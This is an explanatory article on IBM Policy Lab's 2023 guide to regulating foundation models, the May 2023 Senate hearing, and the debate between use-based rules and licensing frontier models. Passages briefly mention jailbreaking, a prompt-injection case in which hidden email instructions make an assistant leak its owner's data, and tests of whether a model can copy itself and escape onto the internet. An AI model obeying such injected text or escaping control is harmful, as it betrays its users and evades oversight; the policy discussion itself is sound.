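# IBM Policy Lab's "A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models" (2023)

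## The paper, its authors and the May 2023 Senate hearing

"A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models" (the Guide) is a white paper on regulating foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind products such as ChatGPT. The IBM Policy Lab, an in-house think tank at the American technology company IBM, published it in May 2023. The Guide advises lawmakers to regulate risky uses of AI, and the organisations that use AI in those ways, rather than the models themselves. A rival proposal at the time was for governments to license the developers of the most capable models, so that a company would need official permission before training or releasing one. A US Senate subcommittee heard both ideas at a single hearing about two weeks after the Guide appeared.

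Christina Montgomery, Francesca Rossi and Joshua New wrote the Guide as IBM employees. IBM's short summary, *What policymakers need to know about foundation models*, lists the same three names with their job titles. Montgomery was a vice president and the company's Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, Rossi was an IBM Fellow and the company's AI Ethics Global Leader, and New was a senior fellow at the Policy Lab. Montgomery also co-chaired IBM's AI Ethics Board, which reviews the company's own uses of AI, and sat on the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC), which advises the US president.

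A working group of that same committee dates the Guide to May 1, 2023, in a footnote to NAIAC's *Rationales, Mechanisms, and Challenges to Regulating AI* (2023). The group quotes the Guide's comparison between a system that recommends TV shows, which can do little harm, and one that screens job applications, which can greatly affect a person's economic prospects. It also reports "much discussion and disagreement" about which uses of AI count as high-risk, a difficulty for any scheme that depends on the label. Montgomery also cited the Guide in a footnote to her written statement for the May 16 Senate hearing, *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023).

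All three authors kept working on the subject. IBM AI Ethics Board's *Foundation models* (2024), a company paper on risks and how to reduce them, credits each of them. Rossi also co-led a brief on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the autumn of 2023. According to insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023), she and her co-authors wanted law and policy to cover the whole chain, including the foundation models from which companies build their products. This would reach beyond the deployers on whom the Guide concentrates, but it is far from a call to license models.

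### Foundation models, developers and deployers

Until recently, most AI models did one job each, so detecting fraud and translating contracts required separate models. A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. NAIAC's *FAQs on Foundation Models and Generative AI* (2023) gives the example of a single large language model, a foundation model for text, that can summarise a document, translate it and identify its topics. Montgomery, Rossi and New compare this to learning to cook. An experienced cook can work out almost any dish without starting from nothing, and can invent new ones.

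Their example in IBM's summary is MoLFormer-XL, a chemistry model that IBM trained on data about 1.1 billion molecules. Scientists use it to predict a molecule's three-dimensional structure and, from that, physical properties such as whether the molecule can pass from the bloodstream into the brain. Without such predictions, screening candidates for new medicines or battery materials takes long rounds of testing. IBM had also announced a partnership with Moderna, the vaccine maker, to use the MoLFormer models in designing mRNA medicines.

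The example shows why someone might hesitate to regulate the model itself, because the same training serves several purposes and much of the risk depends on how people use the result. But MoLFormer-XL is a convenient choice, since it is a specialist tool, whereas the models that had alarmed legislators by 2023 could write fluent prose on nearly any subject for anyone with an internet connection. "A Policymaker's Guide to Foundation Models" does acknowledge that these models bring familiar risks such as bias and new ones such as hallucination, the production of plausible but false statements.

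The argument over regulation depends on the difference between a developer, which trains a model, and a deployer, which uses an AI system on or for people. *AI Developers and Deployers*, from the software industry association BSA, explains the difference with the example of a bank. A software company designs a system that sorts loan applications, and knows what data it was trained on and how its features work. The bank, not the software company, meets the applicants and decides who gets a loan, so it is better placed to judge whether its lending is fair and to put safeguards around the system. One company can hold both roles, like a cybersecurity firm that writes monitoring software and runs it on its own platforms.

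BSA would divide the paperwork for high-risk systems accordingly. Developers would document the system's intended purpose, known limitations, training data and the tests they ran before selling it. Deployers would carry out impact assessments, which are documented tests of how a system may affect people. They would also document their own purpose in using the system, the notices they give to those affected and their monitoring afterwards. Privacy law in many countries already divides duties in a similar way between the company that decides why to process personal data and the company that processes it on instruction.

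Foundation models complicate this picture. The developer in the bank example knew it was building a loan-sorting system. The developer of a general language model may not know that a bank is using it on loan applications, and the bank may know almost nothing about how the model was trained. Often another company has adapted the model before it reaches the bank. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early and very long survey of the field, points out that a company which finds a bias in its adapted version has no automatic way of reporting it to the original developer. Putting the duties on deployers assigns them to whoever knows how the model is used, but does not by itself give deployers the knowledge they would need about the model.

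### Precision regulation before 2023

IBM has favored regulating uses of AI since before the public excitement over chatbots. The company calls this precision regulation, meaning rules that target specific uses of AI and grow stricter with the risk of the use. IBM had already used the phrase about illegal online content when Montgomery and Ryan Hagemann, a co-director of the Policy Lab, applied it to face recognition in *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition* in November 2019. They distinguished between software that detects a face in a picture, software that unlocks a phone for its owner, and software that searches a database for a match. They argued that a smartphone and a police body camera should not fall under the same rules. They wanted consent requirements, export controls on software that searches databases, and published reports on police use, and they said mass surveillance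 and racial profiling should be off-limits.

IBM called for regulation of facial recognition in response to bans and restrictions in San Francisco and other cities. Axios' *IBM calls for regulation to avoid facial recognition bans* (2019) observed that the companies calling for rules stood to gain from keeping the market open. Although IBM had argued against banning a whole category of technology, it later voluntarily gave up its general-purpose face recognition products. Montgomery told the Senate that the AI Ethics Board had been central to that decision, which took account of "the risk posed by the technology" as well as the public debate about its use.

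The Policy Lab had a quiet start in the same month, November 2019, according to VentureBeat. Its formal launch came on January 22, 2020 at the World Economric Forum in Davos, where IBM (2020) presented it at an event that its chief executive, Ginni Rometty, hosted. Hagemann ran it from Washington and Jean-Marc Leclerc from Brussels. Leclerc also chaired a regional policy committee at BSA, the association behind the bank example. The day before the event the two directors had published *Precision Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*, the paper in which IBM first set out the approach for AI in general. They made five demands on companies:

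1. Appoint a lead AI ethics official, who answers for the company's risk assessments and its efforts to reduce harm.
2. Apply different rules to different risks. Every company would make a first, rough assessment of the harm its system could do. A high-risk use would then need a detailed assessment, which the company would document, keep for a minimum period and make open to audit.
3. Don't hide the AI. Companies would tell consumers and businesses what a system is for, without having to publish source code or trade secrets. Harmless applications might need no such notice.
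4. Explain the AI. If a system's conclusions have significant consequences for individuals, it should be possible to find out how it reached them, and companies would keep records of the input and training data for that purpose.
5. Test for bias, both before sale or deployment and afterwards.

Hagemann and Leclerc sorted companies into "providers" and "owners", roughly developers and deployers, and gave duties to both. It is not clear how many of these duties they wanted in law. On bias testing they preferred agreed standards and best practice, "without creating new and potentially cumbersome AI-specific regulatory requirements", and they suggested that companies certified to recognised standards might receive some protection from liability. Chris Padilla, then IBM's vice president for government affairs, was frank about the strategy in Brody and Carville's (2020) coverage of the launch in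 *The next frontier in tech policy*. He said that if the industry simply refused or waited, governments would be more likely to react to some incident with prescriptive rules.

IBM also cited a survey it had commissioned, in which 62% of Americans and 70% of Europeans preferred a "precision regulation" approach to technology and under 10% in either region favoured broad regulation. Few respondents can have heard IBM's phrase before, so the figures must depend heavily on how the pollster explained it.

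The most important part of the 2020 framework for the later debate is how it measures risk. An assessor considers the harm that could follow from the intended use, how far the system acts without a human, and how much the user relies on it. Anyone can answer these questions for a loan-sorting system, but nobody can for a newly trained foundation model, unless the assessment of harm covers hundreds of uses. By 2023 IBM therefore had to say whether its framework still worked for such models. The Guide said it did, provided that lawmakers focused on deployers, and added recommendations on transparency, flexible rules, different business models and the study of emerging risks.

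### Why the question was urgent in spring 2023

OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories objected to the training itself, regardless of whether a model would later screen job applicants or recommend films. Precision regulation leaves that stage mostly alone, and Montgomery rejected the pause in her testimony.

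On April 13 the US Commerce Department asked the public how the government might hold AI systems to account, in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023). The Center for American Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, cited the open letter in its reply that June.

IBM's position faced more direct pressure in Brussels. The European Union's proposed AI Act, the most prominent use-based legislation in the world, imposed its heaviest duties on high-risk uses, much as IBM recommended. But during 2023 the European Parliament added separate requirements for foundation models to its version of the bill. *Developing trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (2024) describes these requirements as the first comprehensive draft on regulating such models. The final Act came later and differs from that draft. In the spring of 2023, while Parliament was still adding the requirements,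 American lawmakers had to decide whether they wanted similar rules for foundation models.

People in this debate often wanted different rules because they feared different things. NAIAC's working group complained that advocates of regulation were not always clear about which harm their proposal addressed, and noted that a remedy for one harm could make another worse. Someone worried about a threat to humanity's survival might restrict access to the computing power that training requires, while someone worried about inaccurate AI might want the people who check it to have more computing power.

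### The hearing of May 16

The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law titled its hearing "Oversight of A.I.: Rules for Artificial Intelligence". Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired it, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was the ranking member. Blumenthal began by playing a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. He then explained that voice-cloning software trained on his speeches had produced the audio and ChatGPT had written the words (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He said Congress had failed to act in time on social media and now had an obligation to do better. Hawley said the hearing could not have taken place a year earlier because the public had not yet heard of the technology.

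Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, asked whether AI was a quantitative or a qualitative change. Existing law with some additions for risky uses might be enough if AI only did more of what computers already did, but there was a better case for regulating the technology itself if it was something new in kind. Durbin said the experts he had heard leaned towards calling the change qualitative. He also doubted that the Senate, an institution meant to slow things down, was well suited to regulating AI.

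The three witnesses had quite different backgrounds. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke as the developer of the models that had attracted so much attention. In his opening statement he suggested that the government might license models above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, was the panel's independent critic. He had founded AI companies but told the senators that he came as a scientist, and an increasingly worried one. Montgomery represented IBM, an established supplier of AI to other businesses, and argued for precision regulation.

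IBM's commercial position differed from OpenAI's. Montgomery said that "IBM is not a consumer-facing company". It helps business clients run supply chains, modernise electricity grids and protect financial networks from fraud. On May 9, a week before the hearing, it announced watsonx, a platform of AI tools for businesses that included foundation models. In its marketing, IBM placed ChatGPT in a consumer market separate from its own. IBM also owned Red Hat, bought in 2019, which sells services around open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, change and pass on. Brody and Carville wrote in 2020 that IBM, after years of lagging behind its rivals, had staked its future on AI and cloud computing but had yet to see much revenue growth from either.

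These interests partly conflict. A licensing regime could have burdened IBM as a model developer, and perhaps also the open-source developers whose work Red Hat depends on, but a leading company such as OpenAI might have found a licence easier to get. Rules on high-risk uses would have spared most of that development work but applied to the banks, employers and public bodies that buy from companies like IBM, and to IBM itself wherever it deployed AI.

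## IBM's case for regulating uses rather than models

IBM's commercial interests do not settle whether its argument is a good one. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. One foundation model can serve a great many uses.
2. The harm an AI system can do depends mainly on the use.
3. The deployer knows the use, and the developer often does not.
4. So rules should grow stricter with the risk of the use, and should bind mainly deployers.

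In IBM's short summary of the Guide, Montgomery, Rossi and New call for a framework that is technology neutral, "risk-based and appropriately focused on the deployers of AI systems". A rule about lending would then apply to a bank whether it used a foundation model, an older kind of AI or, presumably, non-AI software such as a spreadsheet.

*Testimony of Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023) makes this case to senators by comparing a model to a wrench. Someone can use a wrench to assemble a desk or build an airplane, and the rules for desks and airplanes do not start from the wrench. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, later compared models to computer chips instead. In remarks printed by the Daily Tribune (2025), he argued that governments never licensed the invention of new chips but do regulate when, where and how people use them.

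A foundation model is not very much like a wrench, though. A wrench stays in the factory, whereas the model becomes part of the finished product, and so do its faults. That makes it more like an aircraft engine, which aviation regulators certify separately from the plane. IBM could reasonably reply that regulators certify the engine for a known purpose, while a language model has no single purpose. But a bank or hospital would still be using a component that nobody has certified for any purpose.

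The third premise also needs support, because knowing how a model is used only helps if the deployer can act on that knowledge. In *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (2023), her written answers to the senators' follow-up questions, Montgomery asked for rules aimed at "those entities that are best equipped to remediate problems". That is usually the deployer, but IBM AI Ethics Board warned in 2024 that if a developer prepares its training data badly, corrections after training and deployment might not be enough to make the model behave properly. By Montgomery's test, a rule about that problem should bind the developer.

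IBM's second argument was that technology changes quickly. In *How to keep AI development moving without compromising safety and security*, Montgomery and Rossi predicted that regulating AI at the level of the technology would lead to a "whack-a-mole approach". A rule about credit decisions could outlast several generations of models. But people also keep finding new uses for general-purpose models, so a legislature that lists high-risk uses one at a time would have to keep adding to its list.

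Some scholars share IBM's view of what a risk-based law should look like. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a journal article on the EU's AI Act, argues that the Act's separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with a risk-based approach. But in IBM's *Media Alert* (2024), Montgomery praised the Act as smart legislation, especially its risk-based approach, even though it also sets rules for general-purpose models. Those rules cover IBM's own Granite, as IBM's *What is the Artificial Intelligence Act of the European Union* explains.

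### The Guide's four recommendations

Along with its general advice, the guide recommends that policymakers promote transparency, use flexible approaches, distinguish between kinds of business models, and carefully study emerging risks. The summary describes each recommendation in only a few words. IBM's other statements show roughly what the recommendations would mean in law, though connecting the two is partly inference.

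On transparency, IBM's Christina Montgomery asked Congress for two kinds of disclosure. Whoever puts an AI system in front of people should have to tell them that they are dealing with AI and whether they can turn to a human instead. Developers should have to disclose technical information about how they built a model, how well it performs and what data they trained it on. She wanted this to give society "better visibility into how these models operate". It would also give deployers knowledge of the model that they otherwise lack. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, likewise argues that companies further down the chain need documentation to comply with the rules that apply to them. Developers were disclosing little voluntarily. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, described "pervasive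 opacity" in the field when it argued for transparency duties in the EU's law.

"Flexible approaches" is a vaguer phrase. It may mean what IBM proposed in its 2020 paper on precision regulation. That paper proposed that governments ask standards bodies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the United States, to bring companies and others together to agree on definitions and benchmarks, and that governments help pay for places to test AI systems. These measures would not directly bind any company. IBM argued that gradual changes leave innovators room to adapt, but a company can ignore a voluntary standard unless a customer, an insurer or a court expects it to comply.

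IBM's own interest is easiest to see in the recommendation on business models. An earlier IBM paper had urged policymakers to consider how different consumer-facing businesses built on data pose different kinds of risk. Montgomery and Rossi wrote that IBM applied its models in specific business domains "rather than open domains". Lawmakers who followed the recommendation would presumably set stricter requirements for a company that opens a chatbot to the public than for one that sells models to businesses under contract. The distinction has some merit, because a supplier with a few hundred corporate clients can find out what they are doing, while a company with a hundred million anonymous users mostly cannot.

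But distinguishing between business models fits badly with the rest of the Guide. By IBM's standards, restaurant tips from a public chatbot are low risk and a bank's lending decisions are high risk. Yet the bank's supplier would get the lighter rules because it sells to a business. IBM still repeated the idea in its September 2024 agenda for Europe, which asked governments to "differentiate between business models", this time under the heading of digital competitiveness (IBM, 2024).

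The last recommendation, to study emerging risks, applies to governments more than companies. Curioni (2023), the head of IBM's research in Europe, wrote in *AI is getting smarter. With foundation models, proper guardrails are crucial* that policymakers should assess their existing frameworks because foundation models can amplify old risks and create new ones. In her written answers, Montgomery asked more specifically for mechanisms to find gaps where AI might harm consumers directly and no existing agency had the power to deal with it. Governments would then add new rules only for harms that existing rules did not cover.

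The AI Ethics Board's 2024 paper illustrates what such a study can find. It sorts risks into those that earlier AI already had, those that foundation models amplify, and those that are new. Deliberately corrupting training data is an old risk, and making deepfakes of people without their consent is an amplified one. The new risks include hallucination, employees typing confidential information into prompts, and "jailbreaking", which means getting a model to bypass its guardrails. A deployer can train its staff not to paste client files into a chatbot, but it has much less control over how easily someone can jailbreak a model that another company trained.

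### Precision regulation in Montgomery's testimony

Montgomery described precision regulation to the Senate as having four elements:

- **Different rules for different risks.** The strictest rules would apply to the uses with the greatest risk to people and society.
- **Clearly defined risks.** Government would give guidance on which uses are inherently high-risk, judging partly by how bad the harm could be and how likely it is.
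- **Transparency.** This covers both the notices to consumers and the technical disclosure by developers.
- **Showing the impact.** Companies would have to carry out impact assessments for higher-risk uses, including tests for bias, and attest that they had done so.

She wanted the definitions so that developers and deployers would know which requirements apply to a tool "they are building for a specific end use". The developer of a foundation model may have no specific end use in mind, so for these models the definitions would mostly help the companies that adapt or deploy them.

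Montgomery told the senators that it would be a serious error to regulate AI "in a vacuum", apart from its applications. She promised that a risk-based approach would cover any application, including unforeseen ones, and would hold those responsible for harm accountable.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it. A software firm builds the model into an email program, a travel site has it recommend restaurants, and a bank has it read loan applications and suggest which to approve. Montgomery used emails, restaurants and credit as her examples of why rules should differ, but did not spell out each company's duties. Applied to these companies, her proposals come out roughly like this:

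| Use | What the deployer would owe | What the developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails | Little beyond existing law, since the user knows the tool is AI (inference) | Technical disclosure about the model and its training data (testimony) |
| Recommending restaurants | A notice that the customer is talking to AI, and whether a person is available (testimony) | The same disclosure (testimony) |
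| Helping to decide loans | An impact assessment with bias tests, and an attestation (testimony); continual monitoring and a notice to applicants (inference from her wider proposals) | The same disclosure (testimony), in enough detail for the bank to do its tests (inference) |

The developer's duty is the same in all three cases because it applies to the model rather than its use. So IBM's scheme does include a mild rule for models themselves.

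The bank has the hardest job. It would run old applications through the system and compare the suggestions for groups such as men and women with similar incomes and repayment records. If it finds that the system marks down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, it can reword its instructions to the model, have an employee review every refusal, or drop the product. But it cannot easily tell whether the fault lies in the training data, and it cannot retrain a model that it only rents access to. American law already forbids lenders to discriminate and requires them to give reasons for refusing credit, so the bank is responsible whatever the cause.

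IBM thinks regulation should target the uses of AI rather than the models. Its CEO, Arvind Krishna, made the point again in a television interview in May 2026. According to JBizNews' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna warns Washington must find ‘Goldilocks’ middle ground*, he said banking regulators did not treat AI as a different technology but "were always going to regulate the use case". In *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*, the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, compares a model that summarises a restaurant menu with one that summarises a patient's symptoms. The risks differ even though the technical task is the same, and the group does not want developers to have to "micromanage" what happens downstream.

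Responsibility gets harder to assign once the bank changes the model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, distinguishes between systems a company builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an online interface, and systems a supplier builds or fine-tunes (trains further on specialised data) for a customer. If the bank fine-tunes the model on its own past lending decisions, any bias may come from those records, and the bank has become something of a developer. IBM's business encourages this. Montgomery said the company was focused on "enabling our clients to be AI creators", according to the Tyler Morning Telegraph's *IBM exec explains the difference between it and prominent AI competitors*. Under a use-based law, those clients would carry the deployer's duties and presumably some of the developer's.

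### Disclosure, impact assessments and ethics boards

IBM discloses how a model works and performs in a document called an AI FactSheet. It offers a toolkit for writing FactSheets, which Montgomery compared to the nutrition labels on food. Nutrition labels are useful because every manufacturer has to measure the same things in the same way and a regulator can check the figures. A developer that designs its own label can leave out anything embarrassing. Montgomery asked Congress to require disclosure, which would partly fix this, but she did not say who would verify what developers disclosed.

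The AI Ethics Board noted in a 2024 paper that without standard requirements, companies may disclose less in order to protect trade secrets and stop others from copying their models, which is a reason not to rely on goodwill. It is therefore odd that when Senator Durbin asked which rules IBM supported, Montgomery, in her written answers of June 5, 2023, listed disclosure for "consumer-facing uses of AI" but not disclosure of technical information by developers. The list was short, and she may simply have left it out. Still, deployers depend on technical disclosure more than on any other part of the scheme.

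Impact assessments are a stronger requirement, because they apply to high-risk uses and require evidence. But the company would test its own system and attest to the results itself. Montgomery's testimony does not provide for an outside auditor or for publication, although IBM's 2020 framework called for auditable records. In the loan example, an applicant who suspected bias would have no obvious way to see the bank's results.

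The remaining safeguard is strong internal governance, which Montgomery said firms active in AI "must have (or be required to have)". This includes a lead ethics official and an ethics board or similar body. IBM has both, and its board can point to a real decision, the withdrawal from general-purpose face recognition. But an ethics board answers to the company that appoints it. Montgomery still expected good behaviour because she thought customers would "vote with their wallets" if a business used AI irresponsibly. That may work for a shopper, but an AI supplier's customer is the bank, and the person the bank wrongly turns down had no say in choosing the model.

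### Liability: the June answers and Krishna's interview

People harmed by AI despite disclosure and self-testing may want to sue. Altman had said at the hearing that AI needed a new framework for liability, and Durbin asked Montgomery in writing whether she agreed. She disagreed, writing that there might be "discrete situations" in which AI causes a new kind of harm, but that the common law, the body of rules judges have built up case by case, could for the most part work through such questions. She also opposed extending Section 230 to AI. That provision of a 1996 law protects online platforms from liability for most of what their users post.

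In two other answers, she proposed limits on who could enforce a new AI law. She wanted the relevant agencies to enforce it, with no private right of action, so individuals could not sue under it. She also wanted federal rules to preempt state laws on similar concerns. But she suggested that a national privacy law could include accountability mechanisms for AI systems that make consequential decisions about people.

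In late summer, Krishna was still talking mainly about uses, and told the people behind bad ones to expect "penalties, fines and criminal cases" (Business Insider India, 2023). He was blunter in October, when he told POLITICO that Washington should hold developers liable for flaws in their systems that lead to real harm, and deployers for harm that their own use causes. According to *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI*, he argued that being "legally liable for what you create" makes people more careful, and that an employer should not escape a discrimination charge because it used AI. He acknowledged that IBM would face legal risk too, but thought its risk was smaller because it mostly builds models for companies with a financial interest in obeying the law, whereas anyone can use ChatGPT or Meta's Llama 2. He did not explain how lawmakers should enforce any of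 this.

Neither Montgomery nor Krishna wanted Congress to give AI companies the kind of shield that Section 230 gives platforms. The common law that Montgomery relied on already allows suits against a developer whose carelessness injures someone. If Krishna only meant that courts should stay open to such suits, he was repeating her position more forcefully. A later IBM article in IT-Online supports this reading. In it, IBM argues that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud, for example, should be liable for the harm, and rejects a broad shield "irrespective of reasonable care". That phrase suggests that IBM meant liability for carelessness, not for every harm a model causes.

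Krishna and Montgomery are harder to reconcile on what Congress should do. After President Biden's executive order on AI at the end of October, Krishna said that legislation should make companies legally liable for their models, according to Storyboard18's *Having safeguards is better than having no guardrails*. Less than five months earlier, Montgomery had told the Senate that AI needed no new liability framework. A short statute confirming that existing law applies to AI might satisfy both, but one that created a new ground for suing developers would contradict Montgomery's answer.

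Preemption also creates a difficulty within Montgomery's own answers. She did not say how far it should go, and most US common law on injuries is state law. If a federal AI law displaced only state AI statutes, the courts could carry on as she expected, but if it also displaced state common law claims, it would remove much of the protection she had given as the reason no new framework was needed.

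In May 2023 the Guide recommended that policy focus on deployers, but by the autumn IBM was naming both developers and deployers. It has continued to do so. In its statement in the German parliament's lobby register, IBM asks legislators to hold developers and deployers each responsible in the context in which they develop or deploy AI.

IBM also backed the idea financially. In September 2023, Krishna described a hypothetical payments company that uses AI-written code for 15 years before someone discovers that it may infringe a copyright. Fortune (2023) reported that one possible solution was for the technology's provider to share the liability with its clients. At the end of that month, IBM promised legal cover to business customers accused of unintentionally infringing intellectual property by using its generative AI. Microsoft had already made a similar promise.

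That protects only the client, and only against one kind of claim. The rejected loan applicant has no contract with the developer. Under IBM's proposals, the applicant could still sue the bank under existing discrimination law, but could not sue either company under the new AI statute. A common-law claim against the developer would remain possible unless it were preempted. The applicant would have to show that a fault in the model led to the refusal, probably without access to the bank's tests or the developer's data.

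## The case for licensing frontier models and IBM's reply

The people who wanted to license frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, worried mostly about harm that doesn't involve an intermediary such as a bank or employer. A rejected loan applicant knows which bank to complain to, but if a criminal uses a chatbot to help plan a biological attack, the only company involved may be the one that trained the model. A government that wants to prevent the attack has to deal with the developer beforehand.

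Senator Mazie Hirono raised a milder version of the problem at the May 2023 hearing. According to Hendrix, she told Montgomery that people could ask the same AI tool for a funny joke or for something like election fraud, and she doubted that looking at uses would be enough. Montgomery did want special disclosure rules for AI in elections, but a fraudster is unlikely to follow them.

### The proposals of May 2023

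Sam Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away. He also wanted to require models to pass safety tests before release, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape onto the internet, and to have independent experts audit the results.

A lot depends on where the licensing threshold falls. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure would be the computing power that goes into a model, with a limit that regulators would adjust as algorithms improved. He would have preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as help create new biological agents or manipulate people's beliefs. That is closer to what people fear, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists, so a licence for training has to rely on computing power or on a prediction of those abilities.

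Altman also told Hirono that he wanted licences for the far more powerful systems he expected later, not for models with the capabilities of 2023. So the plan would have put little burden on OpenAI's existing products.

Gary Marcus wanted a review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out for new medicines. A developer would have to make a "safety case" explaining why the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified scientists from outside the company would check it. He was worried about models being released to 100 million people without this check. He also wanted an agency to monitor products after release, with the power to recall them. One weakness of the comparison with medicines is that a drug treats a particular condition, so a trial can measure whether it works, but it is much harder to say what a trial of a general-purpose model should measure.

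Microsoft, which backed OpenAI and supplied its computing power, endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI* about a week after the hearing. It agreed with IBM almost completely on rules for applications, and in many areas it saw no need for new laws. But it wanted two further layers of rules, requiring licences for developers of highly capable models and for operators of the data centres that run them. IBM objected to adding licensing to rules about uses.

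Microsoft included data centres because only a few can train such models, which makes them a convenient place to enforce the rules. Operators would protect models from theft and might report very large training runs to the regulator. In sensitive cases they would also check who was using a model, much as banks must know their customers. Microsoft itself ran such a data centre in Iowa, built for OpenAI, with more than 10,000 advanced chips. It said other companies could build their own and qualify for a licence, though few could have afforded to.

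### Three problems with regulating only uses

The most detailed case came that July from Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of the 24 authors worked at universities and think tanks, and others at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which would have needed the licences. The paper notes that its authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. *Frontier AI Regulation* defines "frontier AI" as highly capable foundation models that *could* have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The "could" matters because many of its proposed rules would apply before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous.

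They accept that rules for particular sectors are useful, but give three reasons why such rules leave a gap.

The "unexpected capabilities problem" is that dangerous abilities can appear without warning. Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add data and computing power, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have seemed to arrive suddenly. Researchers dispute how sudden these jumps are. The problem would remain even if they were gradual, because a model's abilities also change after release. Users discovered that a model often solves problems better if they tell it to think step by step, and a model with a search engine or a calculator can do things that it could not do alone.

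The "deployment safety problem" is that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once it is available. They train models to refuse harmful requests, but users jailbreak them. An attacker can also hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant reading it to send out its owner's private data. Anderljung and colleagues add that harm may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see, since the same writing skill can produce a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign. This is very close to IBM's premise. IBM concludes that the law should regulate each use separately, whereas Anderljung and colleagues conclude that someone should check how dangerous the model could be before it is widely available.

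The "proliferation problem" is that models spread beyond their developers. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build it. Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week people had posted its weights, the trained parameters, on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 turning LLaMA into an imitation of ChatGPT, although later work suggested such imitations fall short of the original.

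The problems make each other worse. If a developer releases a model without noticing a dangerous ability, and copies spread, a law regulating how models are used can still constrain hospitals and banks, but it has little effect on criminals or hostile governments.

Anderljung and colleagues wrote that the models in use in 2023 did not appear to have abilities this dangerous, and that licensing them might be an excessive burden. They argued for preparing a licensing regime and investing in tests and expertise straight away.

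### How a licence would work

Neither Microsoft nor Anderljung and colleagues drafted a law, but their proposals fit together roughly like this:

1. **Threshold.** The regulator decides which models need a licence, at first by computing power. Anderljung and colleagues cite an estimate of 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, perhaps more than anyone had used to train a model by then.
2. **Permission to train.** The developer tells the regulator about a large training run in advance. It shows that it has assessed the risks and can protect the model from thieves.
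3. **Testing.** During and after training, the developer tests for dangerous abilities and for whether the model reliably does what people intend. Outside experts run their own tests.
4. **Permission to release.** The regulator sets conditions that depend on the results. These could be none at all, closer monitoring, safeguards such as identity checks on customers, or a refusal.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer repeats a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and restricts or withdraws the model if the risk has grown. The regulator can revoke the licence.

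Anderljung and colleagues illustrate release decisions with hypothetical AI assistants. One can help create new vaccines but can also predict which variants of a pathogen would escape a vaccine, and its developer could release it with strong safeguards. Another can design a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic and autonomously order its manufacture. Its developer should not release it and should consider deleting it.

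Laws often require permission to release a product, such as a medicine, but less often require permission to develop one. Anderljung and colleagues defend requiring it for development because thieves can steal a model before release and a company may use a model internally for a long time. They point out that American law requires a special certificate for test flights of experimental aircraft, and that most laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

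Licensing depends on reliable safety tests, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that methods of testing for dangerous abilities were at an early stage. A regulator that cannot tell a safe model from a dangerous one will tend to approve everything or delay everything. Senator Blumenthal warned at the hearing that companies would "run circles around" a new agency without enough money and scientific expertise. Anderljung and colleagues also saw a risk of regulatory capture, where rules come to serve the firms they are meant to govern. They suggested relying on independent experts, making former regulators wait before joining the industry, and subsidising smaller developers' compliance costs.

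Monitoring is the step that troubles open-weight developers most, because they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Anderljung and colleagues call open release an important public good, but they suggest not releasing frontier models openly until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

### AI Now: duties without licences

Some critics of the industry disliked licensing for almost the opposite reason from IBM. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the American research organisation AI Now Institute, told The Verge that licensing could become a "superficial checkbox exercise", in which companies point to their licence, carry on as before and face no real liability when something goes wrong. She also thought industry leaders talked about hypothetical future systems partly to delay being held accountable.

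AI Now, however, wanted developers to be regulated. A month before the hearing, it published a brief on the EU's AI Act by Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023), *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*. AI Now says more than 50 people and institutions signed it. The brief calls for regulation throughout a model's life, from data collection onwards, and rejects the idea that rules on applications are enough.

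The argument starts from harms that had already occurred. Models had produced hate speech and had memorised and repeated phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. A bank that builds a loan system on such a model cannot remove the medical documents. The developer is better placed to do so, and is often a large company with more resources than its customers. If the law binds only those customers, the developer earns money from all their applications without being accountable for them.

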